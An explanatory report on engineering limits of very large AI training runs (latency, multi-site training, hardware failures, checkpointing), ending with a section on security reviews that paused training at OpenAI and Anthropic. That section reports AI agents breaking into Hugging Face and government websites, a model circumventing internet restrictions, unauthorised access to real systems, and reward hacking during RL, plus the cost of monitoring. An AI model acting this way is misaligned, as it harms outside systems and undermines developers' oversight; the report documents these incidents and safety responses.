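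Optical circuit switches redirect light from one fibre to another without turning it into electrical signals. They connect chosen pairs of ports until the operator changes the arrangement, whereas ordinary switches direct each packet separately. This suits a ring, where each member always sends to the same neighbour, better than it suits expert parallelism. Google's TPUv4 system uses optical circuit switches to join blocks of 64 chips into a scale-up network of up to 4,096 chips, compared with Nvidia's 72. However, one failed chip can disturb its whole block.

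Shou and colleagues propose putting a small optical switch into every transceiver. They estimate that connecting accelerators this way would cost 31% as much as Nvidia's 72-GPU design. Several of them work for Lightelligence, which develops optical hardware, and the estimate has not yet been confirmed on a large cluster in regular use. For a run planned now, ordinary switches with islands are the safer choice, because many operators have already built such networks.

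### Why a run of fixed length has a maximum size

Adding accelerators shortens a training run only up to a point. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, and within a step each layer needs the results of the layer before it. A step therefore has a minimum duration however many accelerators share the work, so a run of fixed length can complete only a limited number of steps.

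Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the resulting limit for a three-month run with 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens. In their simplified model, each layer requires four matrix multiplications in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, half for the calculation on the chip and half for the network. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow at most about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.6×10^15 tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 430 trillion parameters and takes about 2×10^31 FLOP to train.

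Efficiency falls much earlier. As more GPUs divide the same step, each has less to calculate between exchanges, and the links can't move data fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. For dense models on H100s, utilisation is estimated to drop noticeably when training takes more than about 2×10^28 FLOP. At that size, doubling the cluster would still increase its useful speed by about 60% to 70%, but it would gain nothing once latency (the minimum delay of each operation) limits the speed.

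Epoch AI's 2024 study of training up to 2030 instead assumed a nine-month run, a batch that starts at 60 million tokens and grows with the model, and a delay of 290 to 440 microseconds per layer, because large tensor groups must send messages between servers. It put the maximum between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. The longer run and larger batches raise the limit, while the longer delays lower it.

The example is far below these limits. Even at 440 microseconds per layer, its 128 layers need only 0.06 seconds of the 4.6-second step. At the fivefold annual growth described earlier, a leading run would pass 2×10^28 FLOP a little over two years after Grok 4, and 3×10^30 FLOP over five years after it.

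Batch size matters most to these estimates, because the largest possible run grows with its square. With a batch of 30 million tokens instead of 4 million, both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits would rise about 56-fold, all else equal, and efficiency would begin to fall at about 10^30 FLOP. But a developer can't enlarge the batch indefinitely. More tokens make the gradients more accurate, and beyond the critical batch size the extra accuracy adds little. In one common approximation, a step at the critical size makes half as much progress as a step with an unlimited batch. Doubling the batch from there doubles the computing per step but increases progress by only a third, to two thirds of the maximum.

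How the critical batch size grows is still uncertain. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it rises as a power of the number of training tokens. It quotes an earlier formula, 22.91 × D^0.47 for D tokens, which gives about 63 million tokens for the example. A batch of 30 million tokens therefore looks safe, but the formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the example. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. In that study, enlarging the batch during training gave a model with 1 billion parameters a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that which batch size gives the best final model is a separate question, little studied because the experiments are expensive. Larger batches can probably move the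 limit a long way, but nobody has published a test at the relevant sizes.

Sparse models can raise or lower the latency limit on a training run's total FLOP. If a model uses only one of E experts for each token, the limit falls by a factor of E, provided that the batch size stays the same and the number of tokens grows with the total parameter count. The limit rises only if the batch can grow by more than a factor of the square root of E, or more than eightfold with 64 experts. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations with H100s, sparse models stayed efficient up to 7×10^28 FLOP, about three times the figure for dense models, but that result also depends on a guess about how the batch would grow.

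In reinforcement learning, thousands of accelerators can work on separate attempts with little communication, but the model generates the tokens in each attempt one after another. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. If every update waited for such attempts, a 90-day run could make fewer than 8,000 updates. Adding accelerators would allow more attempts per update, but not more updates. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version, although it may learn less from them.

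Lower latency and faster links would help most in combination. Dense training on H100s begins to lose efficiency at 2×10^28 FLOP. Cutting all latencies to a tenth would raise that point to 10^29 FLOP, and NVLink speed throughout the cluster would raise it to 4×10^29. Both together would raise it to 5×10^31. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are a step in that direction, so the H100 figure is probably too low for current hardware.

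### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in one place may want to spread a training run across several data centres. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis infers from the behaviour of Microsoft and OpenAI that they have also worked out how. He says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

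The distance between data centres adds little delay. Light travels through fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop through the major American data centres, which a signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel. An all-reduce needs two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds. If the example's accelerators sat idle for those 110 milliseconds in every step, the run would take two days longer.

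The amount of data is a bigger problem. Suppose two sites each hold half of the copies. Each site adds up its own gradients, then sends 4 terabytes to the other site every step. Sending them within 4.6 seconds takes about 7 terabits a second in each direction, or nine 800-gigabit links. In practice the sites need somewhat more, because adding up the gradients within each site takes part of the step. The equipment is affordable for a cluster that costs billions of dollars, but the developer also needs suitable fibre between the sites.

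Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI still expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A single site seems right for a run the size of the example, which needs at most about 300 megawatts. A second site is mainly useful when the first is late. In the earlier case, where a site waits 60 days for the last third of its power, the run finishes 20 days late. The developer could avoid most of that delay if it could put that third of the accelerators in another data centre with power and a fast enough connection.

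*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such runs by large companies from projects in which volunteers train a model together over the internet. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take six days to send the example's gradients once. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that these volunteer projects are growing about twentyfold a year, and that methods that send less data make it technically possible to train even the largest models this way. It concludes that the projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power to train models of that size this decade.

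### Communicating less often

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting parts of the cluster train separately. Each part, called a learner, has its own copy of the model and takes H steps on its own data. The learners then average the changes in their parameters over those steps and use the average to update a shared model, from which they all continue. Because they exchange data only once every H steps, the total traffic falls by a factor of H. The links still need their full capacity during each exchange, so a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while training continues.

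In both versions, a slow learner delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that removes this wait. A central program collects the fragments from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for more if there is time, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. If a learner stops, for instance because a chip has failed, the run continues.

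They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data parallelism, and training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth between learners. They also combined two generations of TPU in one run. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every exchange waited for all eight learners, and all the time when it didn't, with the resulting model about as good. In a third experiment, doubling the cluster's size for part of the run shortened training by a quarter, while ordinary data parallelism gained nothing from the extra chips.

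These results are attractive for a late project because the developer could start with the chips it has, add older ones, or use a second site with an ordinary connection. With a hundredth of the traffic, the two sites in the example would need a connection of about 70 gigabits a second, which is less than the bandwidth of a single GPU's link.

But the largest dense model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters and was trained on 141 billion tokens, so the example needs about 80,000 times as much computing. Douillard and colleagues report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that continues, it could work at the size of the example, but relying on it without a trial at an intermediate size would be a large risk. A loss of quality might become clear only late in the run, and repeating the run would take longer than installing a faster connection.

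## Keeping a run going when parts fail

With 100,000 accelerators, something breaks about every half hour, and in ordinary training one broken part can stop all the others. If an accelerator stops responding, the rest wait for it at the next gradient exchange. They can't continue without it because the usual communication software needs a full list of the group's members when the job starts, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). The whole job stops, engineers or an automatic system remove the faulty part, and every accelerator returns to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The developer loses the restart time and all the work done since that checkpoint.

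### How often parts fail

If accelerators fail independently and at a steady rate, a cluster of N accelerators fails N times as often as a single one:

**cluster's mean time to failure = one accelerator's mean time to failure ÷ N**

*FFTrainer* (2025) puts the mean time to failure of most GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or 9 to 11 years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one every 48 to 60 minutes. Cables, power supplies and software also fail.

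The formula has held up in practice, though only for fairly small jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours, close to the 8.9 hours the formula predicts. The largest jobs in the study had about 4,000 GPUs, so its projection of one failure every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs goes far beyond the data.

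In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. Faults in the GPUs, including their memory, caused 268 of them, or 64%. (Meta gives 58.7%, apparently because its table lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total instead of 35%.) High-bandwidth memory alone caused 17% of the interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 8%. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

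Meta has since published figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3 (Salpekar and colleagues). Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in both cases, but the mix of faulty parts changed. The share of interruptions caused by faulty GPU processors fell from 35% to 7%, partly because Meta now quickly isolates GPUs that malfunction. High-bandwidth memory became the largest cause, at 23%.

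Two smaller records cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs that recovered 103 times in about 20 days. The table scales all these records to the example's cluster, assuming eight accelerators per server where a source counts servers.

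| Run or cluster | Interruptions | Time between failures with 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s (2024) | 419 in 54 days | 30 minutes |
| Meta's larger A100 cluster (2024) | 6.5 a day per 1,000 servers | 18 minutes |
| Meta's smaller A100 cluster (2024) | 2.34 a day per 1,000 servers | 49 minutes |
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs (2026) | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 50 minutes |
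| 504 B200s (2026) | 17 in 55 days | 23 minutes |
| Beam, 6,144 GPUs (2026) | 103 in 20 days | 17 minutes |

These counts are not strictly comparable because Reflection's includes every recovery, even from crashes caused by expired software credentials, while Llama 3's leaves out 47 planned interruptions. The B200s had only 17 failures, so from sampling error alone the true interval could be anywhere from about 15 to 40 minutes. Llama 3's rate is near the middle of the table, so it is a reasonable choice for the example.

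Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes between failures for 100,000 GPUs at Meta, but the formula predicts 50 minutes based on their job on 32,000 GPUs. A larger cluster needs more network parts per accelerator, and a new one may contain more undetected defective parts. Either could make failures more frequent than predicted, but they may not fully explain a nearly threefold difference. Other companies have published no comparable data from clusters of this size.

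### From the failure to the restart

Before training can resume, the operator has to detect the failure, find the faulty part and replace it. The accelerators then reconnect and load the checkpoint. How long this takes depends heavily on whether the fault produces an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of incidents in 778,135 training jobs. When there was a clear message, detection took about a minute and finding the source took 2 to 15 minutes. About a tenth of the incidents were hangs, in which a job stopped making progress without an error message. Standard communication software reports a hang only after 30 or 60 minutes.

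When network cards failed at Reflection, a bug in Nvidia's communication library suppressed the error, so the job hung until a timeout ended it.

Engineers trace a hang by working out which accelerators are waiting for which others. Meta's tool collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, finds the exchange that is blocking the job, and looks for the GPU that never joined it. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. When ByteDance can't find the exact machine, it removes the whole suspected group, because losing some healthy machines wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a longer search.

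Larger clusters also take longer to restart. At Meta, reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. Finding replacements took up to five minutes if the cluster software had to set up the whole job again. The first training step then took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program had to prepare its data and compile code. In total, a restart with 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. Reflection needed a median of 9.7 minutes with a sixteenth as many GPUs, so software quality matters as well as cluster size.

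### Slow machines, flapping links and silent errors

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. If one accelerator in the example took 10% longer to finish its share of every step, all the others would wait for it, and the run would take 97 days instead of 88.

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 ByteDance jobs from January to May 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs. They used each operation's recorded start and finish times to simulate how long every job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time.

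Defective machines explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Uneven work was a more common cause. The last stage of a pipeline often had more to compute than the others. In jobs with long texts, some GPUs received batches that needed more computation, because the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Programs also paused at different moments to free unused memory. Reflection reduces that delay by making all its accelerators pause together every 50 steps.

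For planning, uneven work belongs in utilisation, because it affects every step and better software can correct it. An accelerator, however, may overheat or develop a defect partway through a run. Hot chips lower their own clock speed, and Meta saw Llama 3's training speed vary by 1–2% over the day as temperatures rose towards midday. A slowdown of that size would add less than two days to the example, but one badly cooled accelerator could add much more. Engineers can find it by comparing how long each GPU spends in collective operations. The slow GPU spends the least time in them, because it starts last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

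A flapping link repeatedly drops out and comes back. A short outage makes some exchanges take much longer than usual, and one that lasts too long makes the job hang or crash. Engineers can find the faulty link by comparing each link's transfer time with the median, since all the links carry the same amount of data in the same kind of exchange.

Estimates of how often links fail differ widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. Measured failure rates are much lower. Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). With 100,000 links, that is one failure every 13 hours. At 100,000 GPUs, Llama 3's rate of network interruptions would mean one every six hours. But both counts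 may leave out brief flaps that stopped no job.

Silent data errors are the hardest failures to trace. An accelerator returns a wrong result without reporting a fault, the all-reduce adds it to the gradients, and the error reaches every copy of the model. The first sign may be a sudden jump in the training loss, an invalid number, or worse results when engineers test the model. Google estimated that such errors occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

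Meta traced 37 interruptions of its 32,000-GPU job to such errors or to invalid numbers, all from seven servers. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers looked up which server held them. For less obvious cases, Meta runs the same training calculation several times on each server, with all randomness switched off, and looks for results that differ. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

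The delay depends mostly on how long the error goes unnoticed. If engineers discover after two days that the model is damaged, they must return to a checkpoint from before the error and repeat two days of training. They therefore need to keep some older checkpoints as well as the latest one.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving more often takes more time away from training but reduces the work repeated after a failure. Let s be how long training stops for each save, t the training time between saves, M the cluster's mean time to failure and R the time a restart takes.

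Saving takes up about s/t of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves and destroys t/2 of work, so repeated work takes up about t/(2M). Restarts take up R/M:

**share of time lost ≈ s/t + t/(2M) + R/M**

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero:

−s/t² + 1/(2M) = 0

**best t = √(2 × s × M)**

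At this interval, saving and repeated work take equal amounts of time, and together they account for a fraction √(2s/M) of the total. The choice of interval does not affect the restart term.

Llama 3's training was interrupted once per 50,700 GPU-hours on average. At that rate, M for 100,000 accelerators is 0.507 hours, or about 1,825 seconds. If each save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 1,825), or about 331 seconds. Saving and repeated work then each take up 9% of the time, and three-minute restarts take up 10%. Goodput falls to 72%, and the 88-day run takes about 122 days.

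| Time between failures | Save | Restart | Best interval | Time lost | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 s | 3 min | 5.5 min | 28% | 122 days |
| 30 minutes | 5 s | 1 min | 2.3 min | 11% | 99 days |
| 50 minutes | 30 s | 3 min | 7.1 min | 20% | 110 days |
| 18 minutes | 30 s | 3 min | 4.2 min | 40% | 148 days |
| 30 minutes | 5 s | 10 min | 2.3 min | 40% | 148 days |

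The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures, and that nothing fails during a save or restart. The last two assumptions become less accurate when the losses are large. A more exact calculation, which allows failures at any time, gives 117 days for the first row, 98 for the second, and about 133 instead of 148 for each of the last two. The simple formula therefore overestimates the time, but it is easy to use and the error is small when the run loses little time.

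Kokolis and colleagues use nearly the same formula but leave out the term for saving. Its results agreed fairly well with the records of their larger jobs. For a 16,000-GPU run on their less reliable cluster, they calculated that saving every 5 minutes instead of every 60 would raise the share of useful time from 70% to 93%.

Saving in 30 seconds is achievable but demanding. The example's parameters take up 4 terabytes, and the extra data the training program keeps for updating them can take up six times as much. Writing all 28 terabytes to storage in 30 seconds requires almost a terabyte a second. Copying the data into the memory of other servers is much faster, because each of the 100,000 accelerators sends only about 0.3 gigabytes. ByteDance spreads its backups across machines that are unlikely to fail together, and can save after every step using less than 0.9% of training time. With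 that overhead, the example run would take about 99 days even with three-minute restarts, and nearly all the remaining lost time would come from the restarts. *SCOUT* (2026) likewise finds that frequent checkpoints in memory make diagnosis the main bottleneck.

Three-minute restarts look optimistic for a cluster of this size, since Meta and Reflection needed roughly 10 minutes. Reflection's run also regained speed slowly, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. The job crashed again 19 times before it had fully recovered. If the example run recovered as slowly, with a failure every 30 minutes, it would seldom reach 90% of its planned speed.

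Goodput does not capture this loss, because the run keeps the work done in slow steps. The loss lowers utilisation instead. Reflection's run averaged 18% utilisation, compared with 21% at full speed. The same proportional loss would add about 15 days to the example's 88, before counting any failures. A developer that measures utilisation only when a run is going well will set its finishing date too early.

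### Better parts and spare machines

If every part failed half as often, the example with 30-second saves and three-minute restarts would take 107 days instead of 122. Newer hardware doesn't always fail less often. The H100 has memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Designers can add spares inside a component. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) calculates how spare lasers would lower the failure rate of an optical link, and describes an error-correcting scheme that could switch to them without a flap. These designs are promising, but no one has yet shown how much they help in large training clusters.

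Operators can also lower the failure rate by removing bad machines. The seven servers behind Meta's 37 interruptions show that failures are concentrated in a few machines, so the average time to failure is not a fixed property of the hardware. It can also get worse over time. In one of the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the failure rate varied about sevenfold over the year, and a driver bug and later a few servers with bad links caused some of the peaks. A power failure can stop a whole site at once, as happened to Reflection several times, and how often this happens has little to do with the number of accelerators. The 1/N formula is best for estimating how the average time to failure of a well-understood cluster will change as the cluster grows.

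Spare machines shorten restarts after a failure. ByteDance keeps some running and tests them in advance, so that a job can use them immediately. In its tests on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 11 times as fast. In the example, hardware would cause about 37 of the roughly 47 failures a day. If each hardware failure put eight accelerators out of service for three days, the developer would need about 900 spares, less than 1% of the cluster. The eight spare accelerators per rack in the earlier network plan would be more than enough, provided that the job can use spares from other racks.

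Good engineering can raise goodput substantially within one run. Reflection's goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of its training steps, after it adjusted its alarms, changed how often it saved checkpoints and improved its detection of faulty hardware.

The best published results are another check on the example. ByteDance ran a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs and spent 97% of the time on useful training. If each failure took the same amount of time on 100,000 GPUs, the loss would rise from 3% to 31%. Meta lost 3–5% of its time on 32,000 GPUs, which would rise to 9–16% on 100,000. The example's losses of 28% and 11% are close to these figures, although neither scaled result allows for longer restarts on a bigger cluster.

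### Continuing without the failed part

Healthy accelerators could also keep working while others recover. Meta's FT-HSDP method divides the cluster into large groups, each with at least one complete copy of the model. When a part fails, only its group stops. The other groups leave the stopped group out of the gradient exchange and continue with a smaller batch. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy one and sends zeros in its first exchange, after which all the groups again have identical parameters.

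Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s divided into 12 groups, spread over four buildings. They estimate that with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart of the whole cluster each time, only 44% of the time would be left for useful training. Their method would raise this to 80%, since training would stop completely for only three minutes and continue with 11 of the 12 groups for the other seven. The 44% does not account for having to repeat work done since the last checkpoint, so the real advantage could be larger.

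The three-minute stop seems to depend on fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. In the experiment, training stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, which lowers the result of the same calculation from 80% to 72%. Meta found that a bug and equipment that smooths sudden changes in power use had each added 45 seconds. It has since fixed the bug and worked around the other delay.

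In the example, the run would take about 100 days with this method if each failure stopped training for three minutes and each repair took 10 minutes. This is far better than spending 10 minutes restarting everything after each failure. The table gives a similar result, 99 days, for five-second saves and one-minute restarts, but Meta's restarts at this size took up to 10 minutes.

Leaving groups out could also affect the model, because some steps then use less data. Meta tested this by training models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removing groups. The training error fluctuated more for a while, but the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Meta's full-size experiment was too short to test the quality of a finished model.

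Decoupled DiLoCo, the Google method described in the previous section, goes further by letting the groups train separately between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports simulations of a cluster of 150,000 chips. The cluster did useful work 72% of the time if every failure stopped it, 88% if it could shrink to its healthy chips and continue, and 99% if it was split into 16 separate groups. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18%, 40% and 86%. The simulations assume that each chip fails once a year, almost six times as often as in Llama 3's record, which makes the test severe. They also assume that the cluster can reorganize itself within tens of seconds, which favours the two methods that keep the whole cluster in step.

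*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group some of the other groups' data as well as its own. If a server fails, another group can supply the missing gradients and the step still counts in full. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this cut training time by 40–50% compared with duplicating the work, but the method requires two to three times as much computing as ordinary training. In the example, failures make the run only 1.4 times as long, even with 30-second saves and three-minute restarts, so a developer training at this size would do better to restart from checkpoints.

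## Security reviews that pause or slow training

A developer can also stop a training run while every machine is working, because it cannot yet show that continuing is safe. A security review checks whether the environment in which a developer trains or tests a model is safe enough for work to start or continue. OpenAI stopped training twice for this reason between July and September 2026. Anthropic stopped part of its reinforcement learning over the summer and announced in November that it had postponed pretraining its next model.

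### What the reviews protect against

One danger is that someone could steal the model's parameters (weights). Anyone who copies them gets the result of 88 days of training on 100,000 accelerators and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The danger begins during pretraining because every checkpoint contains a partly trained model.

The other danger is that the model itself does harm, mainly during reinforcement learning, because its tools may be connected to a network. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during security tests. All of these incidents happened during testing, but both companies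 also reviewed their training because reinforcement learning gives a model similar tasks and tools.

The two dangers overlap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that outsiders could take control of a model and use it to attack the developer's systems.

### How a review delays a run

The simplest delay is a full stop. If a developer halts a run for 14 days, the run finishes 14 days late unless the schedule has slack. The cluster can do other work in the meantime, so the developer may lose less than 14 days of computing. A B200 rented for about $5 an hour in March. At that price, the example's cluster costs $12 million a day, and leaving it idle for two weeks would cost about $170 million. Investigating an incident is much cheaper. Experts quoted by Forlini estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the July attack,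 enough to rent the example's cluster for 8 to 30 hours.

A partial stop may not delay the run. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 30 days, and a fifth of the work uses tasks that reviewers have suspended. The developer can do the other 24 days of work first. If reviewers release the suspended tasks after 21 days, the run finishes on time. If they need 28 days, the cluster runs out of permitted work after 24 days and the run finishes four days late. This assumes the order of the tasks doesn't matter, although it may affect what the model learns.

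Moving work to a stricter environment causes a less predictable delay. A program that downloads software from the internet needs an approved internal copy, and one that relies on a service shared with other jobs may need a replacement. Engineers can make only a limited number of these changes at once. If they have to move 60 experiments and training jobs and can manage ten a week, the average job waits three and a half weeks, but the last ten wait six. The final run also has to wait six weeks if it depends on an experiment in that last group.

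Stricter security also adds ongoing overhead, such as the computing needed to monitor a model. This overhead is smaller than the loss from a long stop, but it applies to every later run.

### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Late July to mid-August | OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
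| 18 August | OpenAI announced that its largest planned RL run was still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted that run |
| 20 September | OpenAI stopped a training run after a model gained internet access |
| 25 September | OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of these models |

After the July incident, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

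Early evidence that Astra's hacking ability might be "critical" was also a cause of the two-week pause in RL training. Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further protections. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped development for safety reasons.

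Other work stopped for longer. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to stricter environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The largest planned RL run was also on hold while researchers did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

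The delay to the largest run may therefore have been longer than the two weeks in the headlines. OpenAI described the run as planned in August and as restarted in September, so it is unclear whether it had begun before the hold. The run lost 38 days if it would otherwise have been running from 21 July, or ten days if it was due to start on 18 August.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which a model in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), which relies on OpenAI's own report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* both point to that date. ANI also quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,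 no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to 2 September, but it may have lost a zero. A longer version of the Reuters report, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month.

The 11 days probably overstate the time most training lost. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this decision came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. If the wider pause began that day, most of the work stopped for only six days. Condon links the pause to the government websites, but the statement quoted by NDTV Profit attributes it to the 20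 September incident. OpenAI's safety case for the affected run, its argument that the work was safe, assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during frontier training. On 22 October the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

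OpenAI expects to pause again as models develop, according to Condon. In the first 11 months of 2026, it had two known pauses, of 14 and 11 days, and about 309 days without one. At that rate, a 30-day RL stage would have about a one-in-six chance of being interrupted, and the average delay would be a little over two days. This estimate is rough because two pauses are too few to be reliable, the rate probably changes with the models, and the calculation leaves out the longer hold on the largest run. A developer should plan for a possible interruption of about two weeks, because a two-day allowance would be too short if a pause happened.

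### Anthropic's pauses and its postponed pretraining

Anthropic had lost time to problems in its training environments before the summer. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began reward hacking (earning rewards without properly completing the task). Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, much as they would after a silent hardware error. The total delay was three days plus any time needed to correct the tasks.

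By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month to the environments in use and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and readmitted them only after repairs. Training can continue during a freeze on changes, so the month doesn't show how much any model was delayed.

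Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. In response, Anthropic paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a system to detect such behaviour during training. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others needed an updated version of the detection system.

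Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. Its announcement was less precise than OpenAI's and did not give exact dates or the share of training affected. If the suspended environments made up a small part of the run, Anthropic could have continued with the rest and lost little time.

Anthropic's next delay was planned. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay will last until at least January. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, puts the delay at six weeks and reports that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up computing systems that better protect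 model weights.

Amodei said that no incident had caused this delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. He also said that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay to training is therefore at least six weeks, but the finished model could be less than six weeks late if Anthropic has more or faster accelerators by January than it had in November.

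### What monitoring adds to a run

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, and in reinforcement learning this is how the model generates its attempts. The 20% does not apply to the computing that adjusts the model's parameters afterwards, so a run needs less than 20% more computing in total:

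**extra computing = share of the run that generates attempts × share of those attempts monitored × monitoring cost**

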